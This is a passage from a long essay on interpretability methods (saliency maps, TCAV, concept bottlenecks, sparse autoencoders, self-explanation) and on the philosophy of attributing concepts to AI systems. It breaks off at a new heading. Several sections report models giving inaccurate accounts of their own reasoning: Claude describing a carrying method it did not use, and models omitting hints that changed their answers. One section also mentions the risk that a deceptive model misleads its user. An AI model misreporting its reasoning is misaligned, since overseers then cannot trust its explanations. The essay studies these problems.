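Two people can agree about every weight and activation in a network and still disagree about whether a layer represents a property, because they accept different kinds of map from activations to properties. Suppose that two units, *a* and *b*, are each either 0 or 1, and that the property of interest is that exactly one of them is active. No weighted sum of *a* and *b* separates the cases (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). The next layer can separate them with two units, one computing *a* −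 *b* and the other *b* − *a*. If both units turn negative results into zero, their sum is 1 exactly when the property is present. Someone who accepts only linear maps will say that the first layer doesn't represent the property and the second layer computes it, while someone who allows slightly more complex maps will say that the first layer already represents it.

Restricting the maps therefore requires at least a partial account of representation. Restricting them to linear maps may also be wrong for some concepts, since Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found properties encoded non-linearly. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists other common assumptions, such as that a concept sits in one layer and stays the same in every context, and notes that methods work less well when these are false. Mallory, in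 *Representation in LLMs*, argues that a network may contain several kinds of representation in several formats, in which case no single family of maps would be right for the whole network. Linear maps also don't completely remove the original problem. They sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the network got the right answer, so even they may have learned part of the task.

Another way to limit the maps is to require them, however complex, to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy dropped sharply. The map had apparently learned facts about Juana and Kristi rather than a general way of finding the recipient. This test seems more promising than a ban on complex maps, because it directly penalises memorising and leaves open how the network encodes things. But the researcher has to choose the new cases, and that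 choice depends on which concept they think the model represents. If they think it is the concept of a recipient, they will want the map to work for "the waiter" and "her sister" as well as for unfamiliar names. If they think the model only tracks the order of names, they will not count a failure on "the waiter" against the match.

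## What each explanation method assumes about concepts

The people who design an explanation tool decide in advance what counts as a concept, and its users inherit that decision. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) surveyed such tools in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* and found that researchers define "concept" in very different ways. Some mean an attribute that people have named, such as a hooked beak. Others mean a cluster of samples that a network treats as similar, a piece of a training image, or a phrase from a written description of a category. Someone who reads that a network "used the concept of a beak" can't tell which of these is meant, and the claim would need different evidence in each case.

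### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours an image according to how much each part affected a classifier's output. To make the simplest kind, a program calculates how the raw score for a label would change if each pixel alone became slightly brighter. If raising a pixel's value by 0.01 would raise the score for "dog" by 0.03, that pixel gets the value 3. A pixel that makes no difference gets 0. These values form the gradient of the score.

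The map shows which pixels mattered most to the output "dog". Taken literally, this attributes no concept to the network. But when the bright patch covers the animal's face, people tend to read the map as "The network recognised the dog by its face." That reading assumes that the network recognises dogs and that it treated those pixels as a face.

An attribution map shows where the important pixels are, but not what the network detected in them. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe a network that identified a bird as a Northern Flicker. The map highlighted the head, which has a black eye and a red stripe, but didn't show whether colour, shape or both had mattered. In another example, the maps for three estimates of people's ages all highlighted the eyes. Further analysis suggested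 that the network had responded to a child's large irises, a young adult's more visible eyebrows and an old person's wrinkles.

For that analysis, Achtibat and colleagues separated the contributions of different channels in the network and collected example images for each channel. This gives users some evidence of what the network responded to as well as where. People still name the channels, though. The researchers called two of them "red spot" and "black eyes" based on what they describe as their own subjective understanding of the examples.

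A saliency map can also be wrong about which parts of an image mattered to the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on the network they are supposed to explain. In one test, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the new maps with the originals. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled image labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map hardly changes in these tests, it can't be evidence of what the original network had learned to recognise.

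Plain gradient maps changed substantially and so passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while working backwards through the network, produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Two other methods gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs, which show whether a pixel raised or lowered the score, no longer matched the originals, and anyone judging by eye could have missed the change.

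Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images partly explained the earlier sanity-check results. If an image contains only a handwritten digit on a blank background, even a random network's map may reasonably highlight the digit. They trained a network on pairs of pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label. With both plain gradients and guided backpropagation, the random network's maps highlighted both pictures, while the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso. Guided backpropagation can therefore be sensitive to what a network has learned.

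A useless method can also pass the randomisation test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that maps made of random speckle would get excellent scores, because any two of them would be unrelated. A good map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers change. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake should stay dark on the map whatever the upper layers do. When Binder and colleagues covered highly rated regions with blurred patches and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than the gradient methods that had beaten it on the randomisation test.

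Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation tests shouldn't be used to rank methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise treats passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the layer-by-layer test but omits a similarity measure because of Binder's findings. Tests that cover parts of the image also depend on researchers' choices. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, finds that the results vary with the size of the altered regions, what replaces them, and whether researchers track the score of the predicted label or the correct one.

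Even a map that depends on the network in the right way can mislead someone who wants to know what would change the output. Integrated gradients, a popular method, adds up a feature's effects along a path from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual input. The values for all the features sum to the difference between the output at the baseline and the output at the actual input. Suppose two credit models use income as their only input, the baseline is 0, and Lucie's income is 1. Both models give a score of 0 at the baseline and 1 at Lucie's income, so income gets the value 1 in both cases. But model A's score rises steadily and keeps rising past Lucie's income, while model B's score peaks at 1.5 at an income of 0.75 and is still falling at Lucie's income. A small rise in income would therefore raise her score under model A and lower it under model B.

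Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, integrated gradients and a related method called SHAP can do no better than random guessing at such questions. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on altered inputs. For instance, an engineer could replace the snow with grass in many photographs to find out whether snow affects the output "wolf". She needs the concept of snow to do this, but she doesn't have to assume that the network has it.

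### Concept activation vectors

Many users want an answer in terms of concepts such as stripes, not pixels. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method for this called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. It has four steps:

1. An analyst collects images that show the concept, along with a set of random images.
2. A program runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer.
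3. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the concept's examples.
4. For each image in a category, the program works out whether moving the activations slightly in the direction of v would raise the category's score.

The quantity in the last step is the directional derivative:

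S = g · v

Here g is the gradient of the category's score with respect to the layer's activations. The TCAV score is the share of the category's images for which S is positive.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether basketballs matter to the label "basketball game", and the layer has only two units. For one photograph, g is (0.4, −0.1), and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). Then

S = 0.4 × 0.6 + (−0.1) × 0.8 = 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16

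A step of 0.01 along the concept vector would raise the score by about 0.0016. If S is positive for 80 of 100 photographs of games, the TCAV score is 0.8. Only the sign of S affects the TCAV score, so a photograph with an S of 0.0001 contributes as much as one with an S of 0.16.

The user gets the explanation "The concept of a basketball was important to the label 'basketball game'." This assumes that the direction v represents basketballs in the network, and that the network uses v to identify basketball games.

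Kim and colleagues tested the method in a controlled experiment. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions, some of which were wrong, then tested the networks without captions to estimate how much each had relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely followed these estimates. Fifty people used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption had mattered more, and they were right only 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

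TCAV has the problem Räz described, which is that a set of examples doesn't determine which concept they are examples of. Suppose every basketball in the engineer's collection is orange. An analyst interested in the colour orange could have chosen the same photographs and would have got the same vector and the same 0.16. So the engineer can't tell from that number whether the colour, the ball or both mattered.

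A positive score for "basketball" may combine opposing effects. Suppose that the layer's first unit responds to orange and its second to the black seams of a ball. The colour then contributes 0.24 to the score, while the seams lower it by 0.08. A user who learned only that "basketball" had a positive effect would expect a blue basketball to raise the score, but in this network its seams would lower it. The engineer would need photographs of blue basketballs and orange pumpkins to discover this. Separate vectors for orange, (1, 0), and for seams, (0, 1), would give 0.4 and −0.1.

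Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by repeating the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test removed a "dotted" concept that had scored highly for zebras at one layer. It wouldn't catch the problem with the orange basketballs, because every repetition would compare the same orange balls with a new random set. One of their own vectors, made from photographs of chief executives, may have had a similar problem. When they used it to sort pictures of stripes, the three closest matches were all pinstripes, perhaps because executives wear suits and ties.

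*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* removes the need to choose examples by hand, so its method can find concepts that no analyst suspected. The method cuts the images of a category into segments, groups segments that produce similar activations, and calculates a TCAV score for each group. For ImageNet's "basketball" category, the most important group showed players' jerseys, not balls. The researchers then inspected 50 of the training images and found jerseys in 48.

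But a person still had to name the group "jerseys". When the researchers asked 30 people to describe such groups in one word, an average of 56 per cent chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The choice of name affects what a user would expect the network to do with a photograph of someone seen from behind, which shows a person but no face.

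### Concept bottleneck models

Engineers can build concepts into a network instead of searching for them after training. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. One part of the network turns an image into a short list of numbers, each labelled with a concept such as "hooked beak" or "black wings". A second part receives only this list and predicts the image's category. People label the training images with both the concepts and the category, and training penalises errors in both.

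A model might give a user the explanation "This is a parrot because it has a hooked beak (0.95)." She can change the 0.95 to 0 and see whether the final label changes. Poeta and colleagues describe such models as inherently transparent, at least to some extent. The explanation assumes that the network recognises hooked beaks and that the unit labelled "hooked beak" passes on only information about beaks.

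The second assumption can fail even when the unit is always right about its concept. Suppose a unit labelled "red" gives 0.91 for stop signs and 0.97 for fire engines. Both values are high, as they should be for red objects, but the second part of the network can tell stop signs from fire engines by checking whether the value is above 0.94. Training both parts together can produce this difference because it reduces errors in the final label. A user would probably read 0.91 as slightly less confidence that the object is red, when it also carries information about the object's category, a problem researchers call leakage.

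Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. They trained two concept units to detect the digits 4 and 5. A second stage then used only those two outputs to decide whether other digits were odd or even. Neither concept applies to a 2 or a 7, so outputs that carried information only about those concepts would not have helped the second stage tell them apart. It still did much better than chance, so the outputs for a 2 and a 7 must have differed in ways related to the shapes of the digits.

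Rounding each output to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, though it can make the final label less accurate. It wouldn't fix a problem with the concept labels themselves. In their bird experiments, Koh and colleagues gave every image of a species the same concept labels, based on what most annotators had marked for that species. If most crows were marked as having black wings, every crow got that label, including one whose wings were hidden. The network could predict this label by first identifying the bird as a crow from its beak and then turning on the "black wings" unit. The explanation "This is a crow because it has black wings" would then reverse the order in which the network worked.

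In 2021 Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues looked for this kind of failure by making saliency maps for individual concept units. The maps often failed to highlight the part of the bird that the concept described. This suggests that the failure occurs, but the evidence relies on saliency maps to show what a unit responds to. Covering the wings in many photographs and checking whether the "black wings" output falls would be a more direct test.

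### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which produced the Golden Gate Bridge feature described earlier, need no list of concepts from people. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input. In this case the input is a, the activations of one layer of a language model. The autoencoder assigns strengths f₁, f₂ and so on to a large number of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, then tries to rebuild the activations by adding them up:

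â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

None of the strengths can be negative. In the basic version, leaving out a constant added to â, training minimises

(squared distance between a and â) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The number λ sets how heavily training penalises the features' total strength. This penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active for any one piece of text.

For example, the activations (1.6, 1.2) equal the direction (0.8, 0.6) at strength 2. They also equal (1, 0) at strength 1.6 plus (0, 1) at strength 1.2. Both descriptions are exact, but the total strength is 2 in the first and 2.8 in the second. The penalty on total strength therefore leads training to the single direction, regardless of whether the model itself uses one concept here or two.

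Researchers name the features afterwards, by looking at the passages on which each feature is most active and describing what they have in common. Since there may be millions of features, they usually have a language model propose the descriptions. Another model then uses each description to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and the description is scored on the accuracy of these predictions. The user sees a sentence such as "The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was active." This assumes that the model being explained represents the concept in the name, and that the feature is active exactly when the model represents that concept.

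The penalty can make that assumption false. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues found features that seemed to stand for a word's first letter but were inactive on some words that began with it. A feature for "begins with S" might be inactive at the word "short" because another feature for "short" already includes the information about its first letter, and the penalty is lower when one feature is active instead of two. A user who saw the inactive feature might wrongly conclude that the model had no information about the letter.

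In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the idea behind the saliency tests to autoencoders, training them on Pythia language models and on copies of those models with random weights. Features from the two sets received similar automatic interpretability scores. Even a random network turns the word "bridge" into a distinctive pattern of activations, so a feature can reliably respond to the word, and "the word 'bridge'" may be an accurate name for it. But the random network hasn't learned anything about bridges. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is better evidence of a concept because it responds to both pictures and text in several languages, which random weights would be very unlikely to bring together.

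In 2026 Anton Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In some versions, they set the feature directions at random and left them untrained. These versions scored almost as well as fully trained autoencoders on common tests of interpretability, probing and editing. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, trained autoencoders recovered only a small share of those features, although they reconstructed most of the variation in the data. Good reconstruction and plausible feature names are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

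AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published in 2025, tested whether autoencoder features match their descriptions. The researchers took concepts from existing descriptions of features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and measured how well different methods could detect each concept in text and steer the model towards it. A much simpler method was far better than the autoencoders at detection. It takes the average activations for text with the concept and subtracts the average for text without it. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. The autoencoders weren't competitive at either task.

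Dana Arad and colleagues replied later in 2025 that part of the steering result came from choosing the wrong features. Some features are active when a concept appears in the input but have little effect on what the model writes. When Arad and her colleagues kept only features with a clear effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. This finding makes the usual feature names less informative, because they describe only the passages that activate a feature. A user who wants to know why the model gave an answer also needs to know the feature's effects.

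### A model's account of its own reasons

Language models can also explain themselves in words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the 3, the 5 and the 1 to get 9.

The researchers traced the calculation through features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder and found a different process inside the model, with two paths running in parallel. One estimated the total at roughly 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. Together, these results point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

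This account depends on feature names too, but the researchers could check these names unusually well. They plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" should make a regular pattern on such a plot, and any exceptions would be visible. Nobody could check a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge against every possible sentence about it.

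The model's sentence "I carried the 1" means that the model applied the concept of carrying while it worked out the sum. For the sentence to be a report and not just a description of how addition works, the model must also have some access to that process. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned to produce correct sums. Nothing in that training would make the explanation match the calculation.

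People also give false explanations of their own choices. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings and then said they had chosen it for its quality. Claude's false report doesn't show that it lacks the concept of carrying, any more than the shoppers' answers show that they lacked the concept of quality. Claude can describe carrying correctly and might follow the method if asked to write out each step.

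Which of the two an explanation should report depends on the question. A pupil who wants to know why 95 is correct gets a good answer from the school method, and how the model reached the number doesn't matter to her. An engineer who wants to know why the model printed 95 needs the two paths, because they let her predict what the model would do in other circumstances.

For example, suppose she could replace the model's result for the final digits, 6 + 9, with the result for 6 + 0, and change nothing else. If the model carried, it would write 6 as the last digit, have nothing to carry, and answer 86. If it used the two paths, it would combine an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 6 and answer 96. The school method correctly justifies the original answer but would give the wrong prediction here.

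Someone affected by a decision may need both kinds of answer. If a language model advised Lucie's bank to refuse her a mortgage, she would want to know whether there was a good reason for the advice and whether that reason influenced it.

Written reasoning is more likely to describe what caused the answer when the model produces it before answering, since each new token depends on the text so far. It may still leave out something that affected the answer. In another study from 2025, Anthropic's researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

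Models' reports about themselves are sometimes connected to their internal states, though. Later that year, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey added activation patterns for particular concepts to a model while asking whether it noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the added concept about 20 per cent of the time. Such reports are too unreliable to accept without checking, but this result is hard to explain if models only repeat what people say about themselves.

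### What people read into examples

A model's verbal explanation names the concept the model supposedly used, but other methods often show a set of images and leave users to work out what they have in common. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested how people judge such sets. She showed 33 participants photographs of people near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's decision about whether the scene was dangerous. Participants then saw five image snippets, presented as what the AI had seen, and rated how well it had done its job from 0 to 100.

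The study varied how the snippets matched the photograph. The table's example is a photograph of a person walking on the tracks, but the ratings are averages over all the scenes.

| Type of concept | What the snippets might show | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People on tracks, doing various things | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
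| Wrong relation | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 |

Müller expected people to value the generalisation. An AI that groups together people walking, standing and sitting on the tracks seems to have picked out what makes the scene dangerous, while one that shows only people standing seems to have misperceived the walker. But participants rated the two about equally, and both below the precise match. They were much more sensitive to mistakes about where people were in relation to the tracks.

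The ratings don't establish that participants couldn't tell a generalisation from a misrepresentation. They may have noticed the difference but thought it unimportant, since a person standing on the tracks is in danger too. Fewer than 40 per cent of the names they gave to the imprecise concepts mentioned an action, which suggests many weren't paying attention to actions. But when participants commented on variety within a set, they mostly treated it as a fault. They may have assumed that a good AI should find images as similar as possible. Müller suggests that instructions about the value of generalising might change this.

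The AI was also imaginary, so participants could not have been right or wrong about what it had represented. Researchers could follow up with two real networks, one that responds to anybody on the tracks and one that confuses walking with standing, and ask people to predict how each would label new photographs. The predictions would show whether people had understood the difference between the networks, regardless of how important they thought it was.

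The following table lists what each of the five methods produces and what users must assume about the system to read the result as an explanation in terms of concepts.

| Method | Output | Assumed attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | A value for each pixel | The network recognised the thing that people see in the highlighted region |
| TCAV | The share of a category's images whose score would rise along a concept vector | The network represents the concept that the analyst had in mind when choosing the examples, and uses it to identify the category |
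| Concept bottleneck model | A number for each named concept, and a final label based on those numbers | The network recognises each named concept, and each number carries information about that concept only |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features with names | The model represents the concept in a feature's name whenever the feature is active, and only then |
| Self-explanation | A description in words of how the model reached its answer | The model used the concepts it mentions to reach the answer, and can report having done so |

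## Whether explanation must wait for a definition

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever argue that nobody can explain an AI system's decisions without attributing content to the system. If they are right, explanations of AI depend on questions about content that philosophers have not settled. Their main example is Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because SmartCredit gave her a score of 550.

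### Lucie's three questions

Lucie asks the bank three questions:

1. What does "550" mean?
2. Why does it mean that?
3. Which other meaningful considerations led SmartCredit to that result?

The bank easily answers question 1 by saying that 550 is a very poor credit score. It tries to answer question 2 by describing the network and its training. Lucie suggests possible answers to question 3, such as her low income, some late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can point to these in the list of about 100,000 numbers that describes her, but it can't say how each affected the score.

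Cappelen and Dever's argument has four premises, which they don't number:

1. To ask for the reasons for an output is to ask for a justification of what the system said.
2. If the system said nothing, there is nothing to justify.
3. Whatever justifies a claim must also have content. "Lucie missed three payments" can support "Lucie is high risk", but an activation of 13,483 can't support anything unless it stands for something.
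4. Nobody can assess a justification without knowing which contents it involves.

They conclude that explanation requires both content and a procedure for determining which content a system's states have.

Premise 1 is too narrow. The bank refused Lucie, and the people who run it can make claims even if SmartCredit can't. She can ask them to justify the refusal, and they might reply that many applicants with such scores fail to repay. The premise holds only for someone who wants to know what SmartCredit itself took to be true, and why.

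Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that premise 3 is controversial. A normative reason counts in favour of doing something, while a motivating reason is what led someone to do it. Reducing childhood obesity is a normative reason to tax sugary drinks, but legislators might vote for the tax because they own shares in companies that sell bottled water. Some philosophers think normative reasons are simply facts, in which case Lucie's missed payments would count against lending to her even if no computer had a record of them. But they could be SmartCredit's motivating reason only if some state of SmartCredit represented them. The argument is therefore strongest when an explanation is meant to give the system's motivating reasons.

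### What the premises support

For explanations of that kind, the premises support the conclusion that the attributions must be true. If the bank tells Lucie that SmartCredit rated her high risk because she had missed payments, but nothing in SmartCredit represented missed payments, the explanation is false.

Premise 4 also supports the conclusion that people need some way to check attributions. Otherwise the bank could tell each applicant whatever sounded reasonable. The check can be partial. Suppose an engineer deletes the late payments from the files of 1,000 applicants and no score changes. She then has good evidence against the bank's explanation, even without a theory of what gives SmartCredit's states their content.

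The premises don't show that explanation must wait for a full definition of a concept or a judgment. The bank could answer Lucie's question 1 without a good answer to question 2. People knew what "gold" referred to long before anyone had a theory of reference. Cappelen and Dever don't claim to have a complete theory. They describe their proposals as a first step towards explainable AI and admit that Lucie still has no justification for her score.

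We need some theory when two attributions fit all the evidence, as with the identical networks trained by two labellers, one marking stop signs and the other white lines. To decide whether the networks' outputs differ in content, we need to know whether a labeller's intention helps determine content, but we don't need a complete definition of a concept.

### Whether internal structure matters

Cappelen and Dever also claim that the content needed for explanation can't come from a system's internal computations. They argue that explanation doesn't require knowledge of internal structure, because people have always explained their actions without knowing how their brains work. They find it "exceedingly tempting" to conclude that such knowledge is also irrelevant, and predict that attempts to explain AI by studying a network's internal structure will fail.

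Something can be unnecessary for most explanations and still be relevant to others. After damage to one side of the brain, a person may leave all the food on the left half of her plate and say that she has finished. Her doctor can explain this by citing the damage, whereas her own reasons would be misleading. People can also explain one another more easily than they can explain SmartCredit, because they share needs and a language and can ask one another questions.

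External facts might determine what an output means without determining what led to it. Suppose two banks train networks on the same labelled files, in which people with late payments mostly live in certain districts. One network relies on the late payments and the other on the addresses. On Cappelen and Dever's theory, a low score from either network might mean "high risk", but the explanation for the score would differ.

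In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook recommend studying complex networks as biologists study organisms, by finding the parts that matter and working out how they interact. They discuss CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label would show that it mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers found units in CLIP that responded to both images and text, which helped explain the mistake and predict similar ones.

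Kästner and Crook's main example is a study of how an image classifier called InceptionV1 detects curves. Chris Olah and his colleagues proceeded in four steps:

1. They generated images that made each unit as active as possible, then grouped units that responded to similar things.
2. They traced the connections between groups. Units that detect simple stripes and edges feed into units for rough lines. These feed into units for lines and early curves, which in turn feed into the curve detectors.
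3. They considered whether the curve detectors responded only to particular curved objects. Artificial curves with different fills and colours also activated them, which counted against this.
4. They set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their description of the original, and found that it responded in much the same way.

The original circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its process can be described in a few sentences. The researchers proposed that the units detect curves and tested this against a rival attribution, without first settling what a concept is. Cappelen and Dever could fairly reply that the internal structure alone didn't reveal what the units detect, because the curves are in the images. But this shows only that the researchers needed evidence from both the images and the internal structure.

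Kästner and Crook accept that such work takes more time, money and skill than applying a ready-made explanation tool, and that it may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. They hope that patterns will recur within a network and that findings about one system will carry over to others. However, even a complete account of SmartCredit's mechanism wouldn't show Lucie whether refusing her was fair.

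### Treating outputs only as evidence

Someone could deny that SmartCredit's score must have content and treat it only as evidence. Suppose that 30 per cent of past borrowers with scores near 550 failed to repay, compared with 3 per cent of those with scores above 700. The bank could cite these figures to justify refusing Lucie, without claiming that the score has any content about her.

Cappelen and Dever question whether such systems are reliable in new cases. They also suggest that a satisfactory theory of evidence and reliability would come close to being a theory of content.

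That suggestion doesn't account for the difference between evidence and content. A score of 550 could be evidence that Lucie won't repay, that she has a low income and that she lives in a poor district. Unlike a theory of reliability, a theory of content must specify which of these, if any, the score is about, and must allow the score to be false.

The evidence view has a drawback for Lucie, because the bank's reason applies equally to everyone with her score. She doesn't learn which facts about her lowered it. If she goes on to repay every loan, the bank can still say it wasn't mistaken about her, since 70 per cent of people with her score do the same.

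Cappelen and Dever's sceptic, Alfred, takes a more extreme view at one point. He doesn't care whether a pedestrian detector's beep means anything, or what the driver learns from it, as long as the driver swerves. That may be enough to avoid collisions, but a judge shouldn't lengthen a sentence merely because a program's output prompts him to. The judge has to weigh what he has learned and defend his decision, and the evidence view at least gives him something to cite.

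### Reasons without the inner workings

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) defends explanations that describe a system as if it had beliefs and goals. He argues that such an explanation is often good enough for assessing whether a decision was justified, provided it is brief and helps people predict the system's outputs. He imagines a council that bans tall buildings. Residents could study scans of each member's brain, but they would learn more from hearing that the council wanted to protect local recreation areas and believed the ban was necessary.

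Zerilli builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. The easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. For Zerilli, it is enough that something plays the same role in predicting the machine as beliefs play in predicting people. He doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs.

In one of his examples, a program rates a prisoner as high risk if the offence scores above 8 for seriousness and the prisoner is over 21. Anyone who knows this rule can predict that an 18-year-old whose offence scores 7 will be rated low risk. If the program instead treated Hispanic heritage as a sign of high risk, a prisoner who knew this could challenge the rating without knowing the program's weights.

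For real-world support, Zerilli cites a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of a risk assessment program that uses 137 variables. The study found that a formula with two variables, age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending about as accurately as the program did. Zerilli instead takes the study to show that these two variables are enough to predict the program's output. Two methods can be equally accurate and still disagree about many individuals, so the study doesn't show that the two variables explain the program's ratings.

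A rule that predicts the ratings can still be wrong about how the program reaches them. Zerilli considers a program that never receives information about race but uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. An explanation that cited race might predict the ratings well, and he calls it somewhat misleading but still valuable. Which information the program used matters to a prisoner who wants to challenge the rating, because the objection to using race directly differs from the objection to using criminal history. Predictive success is a useful check on an attribution, but it can't distinguish between two attributions that lead to the same predictions.

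Zerilli accepts that some decisions need a deeper explanation. One medical system found that people with asthma were more likely to recover from pneumonia. A doctor who knew that the system relied on this pattern still couldn't judge whether to trust its advice without knowing the likely cause, which was that hospitals treated these patients more aggressively. Engineers also need to understand a system's workings to repair it.

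### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation tells someone which changes to the input would have produced a different output. For example, suppose Lucie's bank replaced SmartCredit with a simple formula:

score = 400 + 5 × (income in thousands) − 30 × (missed payments)

With an income of 36,000 and one missed payment, Lucie would score 400 + 180 − 30 = 550. If the bank requires 600, she would have got the mortgage with an income of 46,000, or with an income of 40,000 and no missed payments. This is true whether or not the formula judges anything, and it tells her what she could change.

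A counterfactual explanation doesn't show a refused mortgage applicant whether the bank's formula is good. If the formula added 50 points for owning a bird, the bank could truthfully tell her that owning one would have got her the mortgage. This would give her grounds to complain, but it wouldn't justify the refusal. Kästner and Crook add that individual counterfactuals don't reveal how a system works as a whole or how it will behave in unfamiliar circumstances.

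Counterfactual explanations use concepts without attributing them to the system, as did the earlier test that replaced snow with grass. This is easy with "income", which has its own entry in Lucie's file, but harder with snow, which has no such entry in an image.

### Learning a machine's concepts

A system may also use distinctions for which people have no concept. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) recommend inventing words for these distinctions and for human concepts that people want to teach to machines. The words should be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to be informative. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of a language model's answers and another made them more varied.

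These experiments show that a new word can help people control a model. They are weaker evidence that people can learn an unfamiliar concept from a model, since people already had the concepts of length and variety. Naming an unfamiliar concept isn't enough to teach it. Cappelen and Dever gave the name S to a property they thought people might never be able to grasp, but the name doesn't enable anyone to recognise a new case of S.

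Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest that people could learn such concepts by conversing with a model that tracks what they understand and adapts its explanations. In their hypothetical example, a chess program teaches a strong player a concept called "super_chess_37" by setting puzzles just beyond her ability. If she could then predict the program's moves in new positions, she would have learned something useful without a definition. She might still have learned a different rule from the program's that happened to fit those positions, just as plus and quus agree on small numbers.

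The method also depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues warn that a deceptive model could mislead its user, and think studying its internal states directly may be better when safety is at stake. They also propose combining the two approaches, so that researchers alter a model's internal states while asking it to explain the effects, then look for contradictions between its answers and the changes they made. Zerilli assumes that the classifiers he discusses are too simple to have hidden motives, so his argument doesn't carry over easily to a language model that might deceive.

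### Defining and measuring together

In a 2017 talk, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy, because engineers could build working systems without understanding why they worked. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied that inventions usually come before the theories that explain them, as telescopes came before a theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. Cappelen and Dever side with Rahimi and add that the field has no account of what its systems' outputs mean.

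The history of temperature, as Hasok Chang describes it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), suggests that a definition and ways of measuring can improve together. People first trusted thermometers because the readings broadly matched what felt hot or cold. They then used better instruments to correct those feelings. For example, a deep cellar may feel warm in winter and cool in summer even though its temperature has hardly changed. Lord Kelvin proposed a definition of absolute temperature only in the nineteenth century, long after thermometers came into use.

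Research on beliefs in language models has made similar progress on a small scale. Probes for truth failed on sentences containing "not", which helped to show why an account of belief should require coherence.

Unlike two thermometers in the same water, two tests of whether a model has a concept can disagree without either being wrong. A model may pass a test of sorting haikus and fail a test of writing them, because the tests measure different abilities. Researchers have to say which abilities they mean, but they can do this without a complete theory of concepts.

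### Logging a system's beliefs and goals

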